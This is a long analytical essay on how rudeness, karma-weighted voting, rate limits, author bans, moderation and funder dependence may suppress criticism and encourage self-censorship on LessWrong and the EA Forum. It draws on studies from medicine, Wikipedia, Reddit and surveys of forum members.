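The best experiments on rudeness come from medicine. In *The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (2015), Riskin, Erez and colleagues put 72 staff from newborn intensive care units in four Israeli hospitals into 24 teams of one doctor and two nurses. Each team treated a mannequin that stood in for a premature baby with a dangerous bowel disease. A supposed American expert, who was actually a recording, appeared to watch by webcam. Teams in one group heard him say beforehand that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel". Ten minutes in, he told them that staff like those he had seen there wouldn't last a week in his department. The other teams heard neutral remarks.

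Three judges, who didn't know which teams had been insulted, scored everyone from 1 to 5. The insulted teams averaged 2.6 for diagnosis, against 3.2 for the others, and 2.8 for carrying out procedures, against 3.3. They also shared less information and asked each other for help less often, which seemed to account for much of the difference in scores.

The scripted insults didn't mention the team's performance, so they contained nothing that anyone could learn from. That makes the trial a fairly clean test of rude tone without useful criticism, but GeriPal's *Impact of rudeness on meded performance* questions whether the harm came from the rudeness or from something else in the expert's statements. A team that hears a famous doctor disparage its country's medicine may start to doubt its own ability, which is different from being offended. The main comparison also treats the 72 people as independent,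 although the researchers assigned whole teams to each condition, so the result is less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

Other simulations also suggest that rudeness impairs performance, though the results are mixed. *Kindness Isn’t Just about Being Nice*, a review of incivility in healthcare, describes an experiment by Katz and colleagues in which trainee anaesthetists had to notice that a patient was bleeding internally. Of those working with a polite surgeon, 91% passed, compared with 64% of those whose surgeon was rude to the nurses, though not to the trainees. *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing* reports a 2020 trial by Johnson and colleagues with 58 nurses, in which a brief rude encounter made no significant difference to overall scores for resuscitation or teamwork. But 66% of the teams that met the rude actor broke protocol by giving two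 shocks, while none of the other teams did. This is weak evidence of harm, because the trial had few teams and found only one striking error among several unremarkable results.

These findings may not all carry over to a forum. The medical teams had urgent tasks in which three people had to talk to each other within minutes, while a forum author who reads a sneer can take days to calm down and answer. The finding most likely to carry over is that people share less and ask for less help after an insult, because that doesn't depend on time pressure. It would mean that contempt makes people less likely to post the half-formed worries and admissions of confusion that a research forum needs. The medical teams never faced hard questions, so none of this is evidence against asking them.

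### Rejection, rules and newcomers

Wikipedia offers something closer to a test of rigour, because reverting an edit rejects someone's work, however politely it is done. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011), in *Don't Bite the Newbies*, analysed 400,000 revisions and found that being reverted strongly discouraged people from contributing. Even so, reverts led to more good work than Wikipedia lost by driving editors away. The main exception was when much more experienced editors reverted newcomers' work, which did especially large damage.

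Over time that exception may have mattered a lot. Halfaker and other colleagues argued in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013) that Wikipedia's stricter quality control, much of it semi-automated, was a key reason fewer newcomers stayed. Both studies are observational, and people whose work gets reverted differ from people whose work doesn't. Still, they suggest that a forum could hold established authors to a demanding standard with little harm, but do itself real harm by treating first-time posters the same way. If so, Achmiz's defenders could be right about established authors and his critics about newcomers.

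Strict rules don't have to put newcomers off if they know about them in advance. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions* (Matias, 2019) describes an experiment on a very large science forum on Reddit. Discussions chosen at random opened with a notice setting out the community's rules and saying that moderators enforced them. The notice raised newcomers' compliance with the rules by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by about 70% on average. Perhaps it reassured people who had expected abuse. The rules covered both conduct and content, so the experiment can't separate the effects of norms about tone from those of norms about rigour. It also measured only who joined in and whether moderators removed their comments, not whether anyone understood the science better. The results are still evidence against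 a rule about "vibe" that nobody can state beforehand.

In a survey of 1,106 scientists by Silbiger and Stubler (2019), 58% said they had received at least one unprofessional peer review, and members of under-represented groups were the most likely to report lasting damage to their confidence and productivity. The survey relied on volunteers' memories, so the 58% may be too high. Gerwing and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying professionalism in peer review*, instead read 1,491 sets of reviewers' comments. They found unprofessional remarks in 12%, and incomplete, inaccurate or unsubstantiated criticism in 41%. At least in the two fields they examined, flawed criticism was much more common than unprofessional remarks, and a civility rule would not have prevented most of it.

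Economists are known for interrupting speakers and attacking their work in seminars, which some of them defend as necessary for rigour. For *Gender and the Dynamics of Economics Seminars* (2021), Dupas, Modestino, Niederle and colleagues had observers record every exchange in hundreds of talks. Women received about 12% more questions than men, and the questions were more likely to be patronising or hostile. The gap remained when talks in the same seminar series and on similar topics were compared, so unless the women's papers were weaker, the harsh questioning was not purely a response to weak arguments. The study did not measure whether the papers that got the roughest treatment improved.

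Nobody appears to have tested how blunt criticism, or demanding criticism delivered kindly, affects the correctness of research. The medical trials measured performance on an urgent task, Halfaker measured edits, Matias measured participation, and the studies of academics measured how people behave and feel.

An experiment could test the effects of harsh wording and demanding standards separately. Researchers could collect a few hundred draft posts on alignment, have experts write down the flaws in each, and send every author the same objections in either courteous or scornful wording. Regardless of wording, they could require half of the authors to answer every objection before publishing. Other experts, who didn't know how each author had been treated, would count the remaining errors. The researchers would also have to record who submitted another draft, because harsh comments could improve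 the average post but reduce the number of posts. If they raised the share of sound posts from 50% to 60% but cut the number of posts from 100 to 80, the forum would have 48 sound posts instead of 50, and 32 unsound ones instead of 50. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an unsound post does.

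## How do votes and moderation rules decide which ideas are seen?

Criticism can only improve an argument if people see it. On LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, moderators decide what is published, other users' votes determine how prominent it is, and automatic rules limit how often people can post if their comments are poorly received. The EA Forum has copied LessWrong's vote weights, agreement votes and rate limits, so most of what follows applies there too.

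### Getting past the moderators

A newcomer's first post or comment on LessWrong stays hidden until a moderator approves it. The moderators announced this rule in April 2023, in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, because many new members were arriving to talk about AI without much interest in the site's standards of argument. Some of them came after Yudkowsky called for a shutdown of AI development in TIME magazine, and accused the regulars of being a doomsday cult. The moderators also decided that new users would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before they could vote.

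LessWrong's moderators compared the site to a university and a first post to an admissions essay. Posts about AI had to meet a higher standard than others because there were so many of them. The moderators saw "something sketchy about rejecting criticism". One reply asked them to make clear that newcomers may challenge the site's basic assumptions, as long as they don't repeat an argument that the last dozen newcomers made.

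Moderators recommended the same preparation to everyone, about 20 hours of reading and thinking, but it probably deters some people more than others. Someone who suspects the whole subject is silly has less reason to spend 20 hours on it than someone who is already worried. Even fair moderators might therefore receive more careful posts from worried newcomers than from sceptical ones.

Since March 2026, moderators have also used software to reject posts that look too much like language model output. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* says authors must put such text in labelled blocks. The moderators concede that they had enforced the previous rule "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users", and now apply the automatic check to both groups. New users still face a human reviewer.

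The moderators have kept their 2023 promise to list rejected posts publicly, so outsiders can now audit these decisions for bias.

### The front page and the Alignment Forum

Moderators sort approved posts into two groups. Frontpage posts, which every visitor sees by default, should be of lasting interest and try to explain rather than persuade. All other posts are "personal blogposts", including most posts on divisive topics or the community itself. Readers have to change a setting to see these in the main list. A post criticizing or praising a big funder's priorities, however good, will therefore usually reach fewer people than a post about a training method.

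The main list ranks posts by karma and age, so a new post needs votes quickly or it drops down the list. Each week moderators also pick about three frontpage posts to "curate". These are emailed to more than 30,000 subscribers (as of January 2025), over half of whom typically open the message. Because personal blogposts aren't eligible, criticism of the community hardly ever reaches this audience.

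The Alignment Forum adds another filter. Under the rules published in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), a non-member's submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and administrators decide within three days whether to accept it on the Alignment Forum too. If they reject it, they give at least a one-sentence explanation. The forum also has its own karma, which only members' votes affect. One commenter on the rules describes the aim as a place where researchers can trust that everything is worth reading, even if some good work gets left out.

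Some of the people left out were doing relevant research. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability describes applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. The student then couldn't answer comments on a post they had co-written. The 2021 rules let people join the discussion of their own promoted posts. Neglect is a likelier explanation than dislike of the student's views, which nothing in the complaint suggests.

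### Votes that count for more than one

On LessWrong, a click on the arrow casts an ordinary vote, and holding it down casts a strong one. How much each is worth depends on the voter's own karma. These are some of the values in a guide by the LessWrong user jimrandomh and others:

| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
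| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The EA Forum's guide, *Vote strength*, gives the same values.

The voting system favours members who are willing to cast strong votes as well as members with a lot of karma. Suppose ten fairly new members each cast an ordinary downvote worth 1 point on a comment, and two members with 5,000 karma each cast a strong upvote worth 8 points. The comment's score is 16 − 10 = +6, although ten of the twelve voters wanted to see less of it. If the ten had at least 1,000 karma each, their ordinary votes would be worth 2 points each, and the score would be 16 − 20 = −4. If they had 100 karma each and cast strong downvotes, each vote would be worth 3 points, and the score would be 16 − 30 = −14.

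Weighting votes by karma is meant to give members who have earned the community's respect more influence than new members. In the EA Forum discussion *Vote power should scale with karma*, one participant argued that weighting helps keep moderation manageable, and said they usually agreed with the voters when they saw a post below zero. Another thought the gap in vote power between newcomers and veterans was too wide. They had seen a couple of heavy downvotes sink reasonable comments deep in threads about animal welfare.

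Members earn karma from the votes of earlier members, so karma-based vote weights reflect what past voters liked. The weights help good reasoning if those voters rewarded it, but they amplify the dominant view, without anyone intending it, if those voters partly rewarded agreement.

LessWrong introduced a second kind of vote for comments in 2022, partly to separate whether a comment is worth reading from whether the reader agrees with it. A reader can now upvote a comment and still mark that they disagree. Agreement votes don't affect karma, ranking or rate limits. One member complained that they have an indirect effect, because people who see a negative agreement score then downvote the comment as well. This would be easy to check by looking at the order in which the votes arrived.

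### Early votes

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether readers copy the votes they can already see. Over five months, according to MIT News, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit to receive one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or neither as soon as they appeared. Randomizing meant that any later difference between the groups had to come from the artificial vote and not from the quality of the comments.

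The first person to see a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it too. These comments' final scores were 25% higher on average, so a comment that would otherwise have scored 8 points would score 10 (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some readers added downvotes, but others upvoted the comment to correct what they saw as an unfair rating, and the two reactions cancelled out. Aral told MIT News that people are more sceptical of others' negative judgements than of their positive ones. The researchers found little sign that the artificial votes had merely attracted a different sort of voter, and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

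This is strong evidence about that site, but LessWrong may offer weaker protection against unfair downvotes. On the site in the study, one reader could undo the artificial downvote with one click. On LessWrong, a strong downvote from a member with 5,000 karma removes 8 points, and restoring them with ordinary votes takes eight newcomers or four members with 1,000 karma. Most LessWrong comments get no votes at all, so a downvoted comment may never get enough votes to recover.

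Established members may also benefit from a small head start. A LessWrong comment starts with an automatic upvote from its author, worth 2 points instead of 1 if the author has 1,000 karma. The extra point is as large as the artificial upvote in the experiment, though LessWrong readers may pay less attention to a single point.

### What happens to people who get downvoted

LessWrong automatically limits how often unpopular members can write. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* lists the rules as of January 2025. It defines "recent karma" as the points from a member's last 20 posts and comments, excluding the member's own votes.

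| Condition | Comments allowed |
|---|---|
| Under 5 total karma | 3 a day |
| Total karma of −1 or lower | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of 1 or lower, and under 2,000 in total | 3 a day |
| Recent karma of −1 or lower, with at least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour |
| Recent karma of −5 or lower, with at least 4 downvoters | 1 a day |
| Recent karma of −15 or lower, with at least 4 downvoters and no more than 500 in total | 1 every 3 days |
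| −30 or lower in the past month, with at least 5 downvoters and a negative total | 1 a week |

Similar rules limit posts, from two a week for newcomers down to one every four weeks. Most of the limits based on recent karma don't apply when members comment on their own posts. According to an edit to the announcement, the escalating limits should affect only members with negative total karma, but only the harshest limits on the list have that condition.

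The minimum number of downvoters is meant to stop one angry person from silencing another, but it doesn't always work. For example, a member with 300 karma might have written 20 comments with a combined score of +6, and four people might have downvoted at least one of them. If she then argues with a member who has 5,000 karma and strongly downvotes two of her replies, her recent karma falls to 6 − 16 = −10. Because she already had four downvoters, she can now write only one comment a day. The moderator who designed the limits acknowledged that people who comment a lot collect a few downvoters even if readers generally like what they write, and that one person can then trigger the limit.

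The moderator was responding to a member who had hit the posting limits after making what they considered a correct technical point, and he thought the system probably shouldn't have restricted them. He wanted to slow down people who write mediocre comments without discouraging those who write controversial or hard-to-judge ones, and wrote that discouraging even one person in the second group was a reason to look for a better method. Technical claims are especially hard to judge because cranks make them too, and most voters can't tell the difference. Another member had waited seven days to post a complaint and was thinking of leaving. The team believed that the limits affected very few people, though one of them noted that rare penalties can still have a chilling effect that nobody measures.

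The limits also affect members whose comments are ignored. If a member with less than 2,000 karma receives no votes on their last 20 comments, their recent karma is 0 and they drop back to three comments a day.

News sites without such limits show how people react to votes alone. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, analysed 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four sites, including CNN and Breitbart. They trained a statistical model to predict, from a comment's words alone, how well readers would receive it. They then paired authors with similar histories who had written comments of equal predicted quality, one received well and the other badly, and compared what the authors in each pair did next.

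Downvotes didn't stop people from posting. Authors whose comments were badly received posted about 30% more often afterwards, compared with 20% more for those whose comments were well received. The badly received authors also wrote worse comments the next three times and became more likely to downvote others. Authors who got no feedback posted about 15% less often and were the most likely to leave. This is nearly the opposite of what happened on Wikipedia, where having their edits reverted discouraged people from contributing. Reverting an edit removes the editor's work, but a downvoted commenter can still reply.

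Readers also seemed to hold a poorly received comment against its author. On CNN, later comments by the same person in the same thread got a share of upvotes 48 percentage points lower than their wording predicted. The true figure may be smaller, because the model explained only about a quarter of the variation in human ratings of quality, so some of the comments it treated as equally good probably weren't. Downvoted commenters may have been angrier or more careless in ways the model missed, and their comments might have got worse even without the downvotes.

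If people who argue about AI alignment behave even roughly like commenters on CNN, dissenters are more likely to leave when other members ignore them than when they are downvoted, and LessWrong's rate limits keep downvoted dissenters from arguing back as much as they would elsewhere. The comparison may be imperfect, because people who argue about alignment under a lasting name may care more about their reputation than CNN commenters do.

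### Who votes at the bottom of a thread?

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka argues that votes become misleading as a conversation goes on. A short critical question under a post usually gets upvotes, because people rarely downvote such questions. Fewer people read each further reply, and about three levels down, he thinks, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a very small group of highly active members with strong feelings about the people involved. The post's author sees her replies downvoted and concludes that LessWrong is against her, when it may be only two or three people.

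If two members with 5,000 karma strongly downvote her reply and nobody else votes, its score is −16. If two moderators with 25,000 karma then strongly upvote it, the score rises to +4. Neither score is good evidence of what the thousands of other members think. A score near zero can also result from a fierce dispute. On the news sites, Cheng and colleagues found that voters divided into the clearest camps when upvotes and downvotes were about equal.

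Habryka gave this account while explaining why he had banned someone, so he had an interest in it. He also wrote that he wasn't confident in it, because moderators don't look at who voted for what unless they are investigating abuse. The EA Forum member who complained about threads on animal welfare had noticed something similar, but that is also only an impression. LessWrong's staff could test the idea without identifying anyone by counting how many different people vote at each level of a thread and calculating what share of the points comes from the two heaviest voters.

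### Authors who ban their critics

Authors can also keep particular people out of their comment sections, a power that *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* introduced in 2018. Members with at least 2,000 karma can delete comments on any of their own posts, including frontpage ones, and can ban a user from one or all of those posts. For personal blogposts, the threshold is now 50 karma. Authors must first choose a moderation style, from "Easy Going" to "Reign of Terror", which commenters see when they start typing.

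One member suspected that the team had designed the rule to suit Yudkowsky. Habryka replied that he had wanted authors to moderate their own posts before he discussed it with Yudkowsky. But he said that Yudkowsky's unwillingness to republish his work there without the power to delete comments had been "a big consideration". Other members worried more about deletions that left no trace. The team agreed to create a public log of deletions and bans, which still exists.

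Wei Dai revived the dispute in 2025. He argued that the rule relies too much on people's rationality, since authors have to judge their critics when they are most likely to be biased, and are tempted to silence the most effective ones. He didn't trust himself with the power and had resolved to delete only obvious spam. He had sometimes thought a critique was poor, then reread it after other people upvoted it and changed his mind, a chance that authors lose when they ban the critic.

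Habryka answered that a banned critic can still write a separate post, which is more likely to get attention than a reply buried in a thread. He wrote that authors rarely ban anyone, and that nearly all the bans on record seemed sensible to him. Wei Dai called such a ban "a localized silencing". It discourages other critics as well as the banned one, makes the remaining criticism harder to find, and stops readers from noticing that the author has ignored an objection.

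The moderator Ben Pace took a position between them. He worried about losing criticism, but pointed out that some people have good reasons to avoid each other. He believed that one occasional commenter had stolen money from another, and thought the victim shouldn't have to petition a moderator to be rid of him. Pace suggested giving authors a limited number of bans, or moving banned users' comments to a collapsed section at the bottom. Achmiz proposed sparing authors unpleasantness by letting them hide a critic's comments from themselves while everyone else could still read them. Pace thought this would feel like a group conversation in which one person pretends not to hear another.

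A separate post is a poor way to raise a small objection. Few people will write one to point out that a graph has the wrong axis, and readers of the original may not click through to it. The low number of bans is reassuring about how authors use the power, but the log can't include comments people withheld because they had seen someone else get banned. Authors with 2,000 karma are also the ones whose mistakes are most likely to spread. Pace's collapsed section would answer most of Wei Dai's objection, since curious readers could still find the criticism.

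### Do dissenting posts score worse than equally good ones?

The moderator who designed the rate limits described how he thinks LessWrong treats agreement and dissent:

| | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with the consensus** | Usually somewhat upvoted | Usually well upvoted |
| **Disagrees with it** | Usually somewhat downvoted | Usually heavily upvoted |

He offered this in the site's defence, and the right-hand column supports him, but the left-hand column is less favourable to the site. If weak posts that agree with the consensus gain points while equally weak dissenting posts lose them, voters aren't judging on quality alone. The rate limits make this difference matter more. Of two newcomers who argue equally badly, the one who agrees with everybody soon earns full posting rights, while the one who disagrees is limited to one comment a day and so gets less of the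 practice that might have taught them to argue well.

This table records one experienced moderator's impression, not a count of votes. He may be more inclined to see a post as low quality when he disagrees with it. The success of a few famous critical posts doesn't show how an average dissenting comment fares. The studies by Muchnik and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues don't show this either, because neither group compared dissenting comments with others.

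To test whether LessWrong voters penalize dissent regardless of its quality, researchers could adapt Cheng and colleagues' method. They would take a random sample of posts and comments about AI risk and remove the names and scores. One set of readers would record whether each piece rates the risk lower than most members do, about the same, or higher. Another set would grade the quality of the argument. This second set should include people who fear AI and people who don't, because graders who all share the dominant view may mark dissent down. The researchers would then compare the karma of dissenting and conforming pieces with equal grades, allowing for the author's reputation, the topic and the date.

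Researchers testing whether votes and moderation suppress dissent would have to include the posts that moderators rejected, since those never reached a vote. They should also recalculate every score with each vote worth one point. If dissenting posts do worse only under the real weights, a few voters whose votes carry extra weight are responsible. If they do just as badly when every vote counts equally, the preference against them is widespread.

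The sample would need to be large because karma varies widely. If scores typically differ from the average by 30 points and the penalty for dissent is 5 points, the researchers would need about 560 pieces of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that penalty.

An experiment could avoid the problem of grading quality. Researchers could write pairs of short arguments with the same structure and the same flaw, one concluding that AI is more dangerous than people think and the other that it is less dangerous. They would show each volunteer from the forum one version, chosen at random, and ask how they would vote. Volunteers who know they are in a study may try harder than usual to be fair, so a small difference in the experiment could mean a larger one on the real site.

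## How much self-censorship is there?

Voting and moderation apply only to what people submit, so estimates of self-censorship depend on surveys. People who keep quiet in public may also be the least likely to answer a survey.

### The spiral of silence

In the 1970s the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann suggested that people who think their opinion is unpopular say less, because they fear isolation. The opinion then looks even less popular, and more of the people who hold it go quiet. She called this the spiral of silence, but accepted that some people speak up however outnumbered they are.

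On average, people are only slightly more likely to voice a political opinion when they think others share it. Matthes and colleagues, in *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people thought their opinions had and how much they expressed them. If half of a group feel that most people agree with them, and half of the whole group speak up, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55% of those who feel supported speak, compared with 45% of the rest. The effect was no weaker online. It was largest (0.34) when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives, which in the same example would mean 67% compared with 33%. Colleagues in AI safety are often friends, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth for them, although the studies were about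 politics.

*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2026) surveyed members of political communities on Reddit. In r/politics, 74% of shared links leaned liberal, but only 59% of active members described themselves as liberal. This gap may exist only because liberals like posting more, so the researchers asked members directly what they would and wouldn't say.

The researchers had a language model propose 40 controversial topics, each with two opposing views, because existing posts would only have given them topics people already felt able to raise. They dropped the confusing ones and asked active members whether the rest belonged on the subreddit. The final survey covered eleven topics, including abortion rights, military spending and affirmative action. Participants chose the view they agreed with and estimated how many other members shared it. They then rated how likely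 they would be to post that view under their main account if nobody else had.

The final sample was 439 answers from 58 people in 12 subreddits.

| | Would post the view | Would upvote it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks most members agree | about 50% | 83% |
| Thinks most members don't | 28% | 65% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that people who thought they were in the minority would stay silent 72% of the time. But about half of those who thought they were in the majority would stay silent too. (The paper gives the share who would post as 47.2% in one passage and 52.8% in another.) Feeling outnumbered can explain that gap of 19 to 25 percentage points, but much of the remaining silence seems to come from temperament and habit. The factors the researchers measured explained about a quarter of the variation in willingness to post, and their model explained 81% once it also accounted for who was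 answering and which subreddit the question was about.

People who felt outnumbered were more willing to post in subreddits they saw as diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more posts. The researchers had expected moderation to make dissenters feel safer. They suggest that people who see posts disappear without explanation may blame the moderators' politics and worry that their own views are unwelcome. The study covered only 12 subreddits, so some other difference between strict and lenient ones could explain the result, but the finding is a reason for LessWrong and the EA Forum to explain their rejections.

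The survey has serious limits. The participants were Americans recruited through a paid research site, and they predicted their behaviour in an imaginary situation. The researchers started with 906 answers from 125 people and discarded more than half, in some cases because too few people had answered about a subreddit. They also left out 74 answers in which the participant thought the view shouldn't be allowed on the subreddit, because they wanted to study opinions that members consider acceptable. As a result, the survey doesn't measure self-censorship of the most taboo opinions.

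Even a moderate difference in willingness to post can badly mislead a forum's readers. Suppose 600 of a forum's 1,000 members privately think that the usual estimates of AI risk are too high, but believe they are outnumbered. The other 400 believe they are the majority. At the rates in the Reddit survey, about 168 of the 600 and 200 of the 400 would say what they think. Visitors and the majority's own members would then mistake the majority for a minority. The same could happen to a majority who thought the estimates were too low.

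Votes may reveal some views that people don't express in comments, because voting is anonymous. When people in the Reddit survey felt outnumbered and wouldn't post a view, they would still upvote it 53% of the time. A dissenting post on LessWrong that gets a lot of karma but hardly any supportive comments might have many quiet sympathisers, though readers may also have upvoted it for being well argued.

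### Reasons for not posting

The evidence about the EA Forum itself is much rougher. In March 2024 Stan Pinsent asked its readers what stopped them from posting there. Some answered under their own names in the thread *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?* (2024). Another 20 filled in an anonymous form over four days, and Pinsent summarised their answers in *This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum* (2024).

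Twenty volunteers can't show how common reluctance to post is, particularly when the question assumes it. People who had stopped reading the forum would not have seen the question. But the answers do show that people have very different reasons for not posting.

Some people hold back because they dread the response. JJ Hepburn found every post and comment stressful, wasted a lot of time checking the karma afterwards, and felt each downvote far more than any upvote. The replies Hepburn found most frustrating corrected details that didn't affect the main point. Heading off every such reply would have taken ten times as much work on each draft, so Hepburn left the drafts unfinished.

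The forum's content manager, who had joined four months earlier and expected users to criticize ideas harshly, found that weak posts mostly got quiet downvotes and that many posts that looked vulnerable got helpful comments. But another member pointed out that unexplained downvotes confuse and frustrate people. He compared early downvotes to a motion to end a debate, which takes a two-thirds majority in most parliamentary systems. On the forum, one or two strong votes can push a new post out of sight.

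Others hold back because they think their ideas aren't good enough. Elisabeth Rieger didn't find the forum unwelcoming, but she wanted to post only if she had something significantly new to add. By default, she assumed that somebody had already covered whatever was new to her. Replying to Pinsent's results, Jonny Spicer defended the high bar, saying it keeps the discussion productive, but wondered whether it made the forum especially vulnerable to groupthink.

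Lack of time is harder to interpret. Pinsent counted "too time-consuming" separately from "lack of time", reasoning that the first suggests the bar is very high and the second only that the person is busy. The user MathiasKB thought that beginners were afraid of ridicule, while senior people lacked the time to write to the forum's standard and then answer long, eloquent and mistaken replies. Senior people still talk, but in private chats, shared documents and emails, where newcomers can't learn from the conversations or point out errors in them.

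Only some of this is self-censorship. Hepburn's unfinished drafts probably qualify, but not a post that an expert is too busy to write. Rieger's case depends on whether she feared looking foolish or just didn't want to waste people's time. To get more posts from all three, a forum would have to do different things for each. Will Howard, one of the forum's developers, doubted that it should promise people gentler treatment, because authors who want others to take their ideas seriously have to accept criticism. He preferred to stress the rewards. He wrote that many people have found jobs through the forum, and that the charity evaluator GiveWell changed how it estimates cost-effectiveness partly because of a post there.

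### Few funders

Fear for a job or a grant is more worrying than fear of a few nitpicks, because so few organisations pay for work on AI risk. Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of getting a grant from any one funder, and offending a funder reduces her chance with that funder to zero. With five funders who decide independently, she has an 83% chance of at least one grant, which falls to 76% if she offends one of them. With two funders, her chance falls from 51% to 30%, and with only one, it falls from 30% to zero. So criticism that is a small gamble in a field with many funders can be reckless in a field with few, even if it is equally likely to cause offence. The risk is also greater when funders rely on the same advisers, because their decisions are then not independent.

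Speaking out may also harm a researcher's colleagues. If their institute depends on the funder she wants to criticise, they could lose their jobs too. That gives them a reason to discourage her, and she may keep quiet out of loyalty even if she isn't afraid for herself.

Something like this seems to have happened with *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a paper on existential risks (threats of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation). Cremer and Kemp argued that existing ways of studying these risks were not yet fit for purpose and might increase the danger. They wanted more precise definitions, better tools for assessing risk, and more room for people with different values. They also warned that taking exceptional measures to prevent a catastrophe could be dangerous.

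When Cremer announced the paper on the EA Forum, she wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half chosen because they were likely to be sceptical, and the published version was the 28th. Many reviewers engaged with the arguments and improved them. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Some, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. They said in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Cremer added that she and Kemp didn't know whether these fears were justified.

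If Cremer's account is accurate, some reviewers went beyond the ordinary work of criticizing a paper's arguments and tried to suppress dissent, because they wanted the paper withheld in case it upset a funder. It was still published under both names. The account describes what scholars thought a funder might do, and no funder is known to have threatened anyone. One forum commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had steadily funded the institute where one of the two co-authors worked, and found it inconceivable that a single paper would end that. If the commenter was right, the scholars' fear was unfounded, but it still made the paper harder to publish.

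Cremer also complained that reviewers had demanded far more proof of this paper than the field did of ideas closer to the orthodox view. That is the right comparison, but no one has tested her claim by giving reviewers orthodox and critical papers of equal quality.

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that it pained him to hear what had happened, and offered to fund detailed critical work on the movement's ideas. A former adviser of Cremer's vouched for her sincerity. Forum members later argued about Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the movement who they said had also been an author of the paper at some stage. One thought that Torres's involvement made hostile reviews more understandable, and that readers should trust Cremer's account less because she had not mentioned it. Another replied that threats to cut off funding would be just as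 bad whoever had written the paper. The story rests mainly on one side's recollections, and the reviewers who tried to stop the paper have the least reason to come forward.

Cremer wrote that many people had privately thanked her and her co-author, and that some agreed with the paper but didn't want their names connected with it. Those people are better evidence of self-censorship than the quarrel over publication, because they held a view they didn't want to express publicly. But nobody knows how many there were, and critics tend to hear from people who agree with them.

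### A "culture of fear"?

Two months later, Evan Gaensbauer (2022), who had been involved in the movement for a decade, claimed in *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism* that the problem was much worse than the movement's leaders realised. Gaensbauer wrote that people treated any suggestion for improving an organisation as an attempt to sabotage it. The post named no organisation, and the only incident it mentioned was the trouble over Cremer and Kemp's paper.

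Most of the people who replied didn't recognise the description. One had upvoted the post but had never seen anything like it. Another, Mauricio, had heard leaders list their own organisations' failings and watched a group present serious criticisms that led to substantial reforms. Mauricio noted that these critics had mostly discussed strategy in private, and expected people to be more defensive about public criticism of a particular person, organisation or set of values. If so, both sides could be describing their experience accurately. Gaensbauer returned a year later, after the FTX scandal had prompted many more complaints, and felt vindicated.

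The user D0TheMath asked for survey data and offered to bet $10 that Gaensbauer's unwritten articles, if posted, would have at least zero karma after a week unless they were badly argued. The bet would have tested whether readers were hostile, but an author can lose a grant even if readers like the article.

Gaensbauer and Matthew Dahlhausen both described something closer to futility than to fear. Gaensbauer said he wasn't afraid of how people would respond, but didn't write because dealing with the hostility wasn't worth the hassle. Dahlhausen thought apathy was much more common than hostility, and no less damaging. In his experience, a critic who doesn't share an organisation's outlook has to meet an enormous burden of proof before anyone there pays attention, while somebody who does share it can win people over in a few sentences.

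### Anonymous accounts

In early 2023, after FTX collapsed, a lot of criticism on the EA Forum came from "burner" accounts, which people create to post anonymously. A member who skimmed recent posts for five minutes found ten new anonymous accounts. The post *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* (2023) called them a sign that the community was failing at something, and started a long argument about what they showed.

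One commenter warned against assuming that people hid their names because they feared retaliation, though that is the obvious reading. The commenter argued that people who say they are worried about their careers get sympathy, so those who only fear being looked at funny will tend to give that reason too, to avoid sounding cowardly. The same commenter still thought that effective altruist institutions punished people for stepping out of line about as much as other white-collar employers did, but mostly for things like supporting a disfavoured organisation and seldom for forum posts.

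Another commenter suspected an information cascade. A few people claim that critics suffer for speaking openly, so other critics post anonymously, which makes the claim look true and leads even more people to hide their names. The number of anonymous accounts could then rise without anyone having suffered. This resembles the spiral of silence, except that people misjudge the danger of speaking openly rather than the popularity of their opinion.

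Many anonymous posters were hiding their names from people outside effective altruism, not from effective altruists. One said the same things openly at a local group, but feared that journalists and future employers would search for their name. Several had jobs outside the movement where reputation mattered. An anonymous account shows that someone sees a risk in using their name, but not who they're worried about. A count of these accounts also leaves out everyone who decided not to speak.

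Some employers and critics offered evidence that speaking openly carries little penalty. A senior member of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, wrote that it ignores applicants' forum history when hiring and relies mainly on test tasks, and that several of the forum's highest-karma users work there. A colleague added that a good post might lead to an invitation to apply. Under such a policy, unpopular or brave comments would have little effect on an applicant's chances, but this is only one employer's policy. Someone else at the organisation had once doubted whether its hiring process could distinguish people who understood the problems from people who knew the right things to say.

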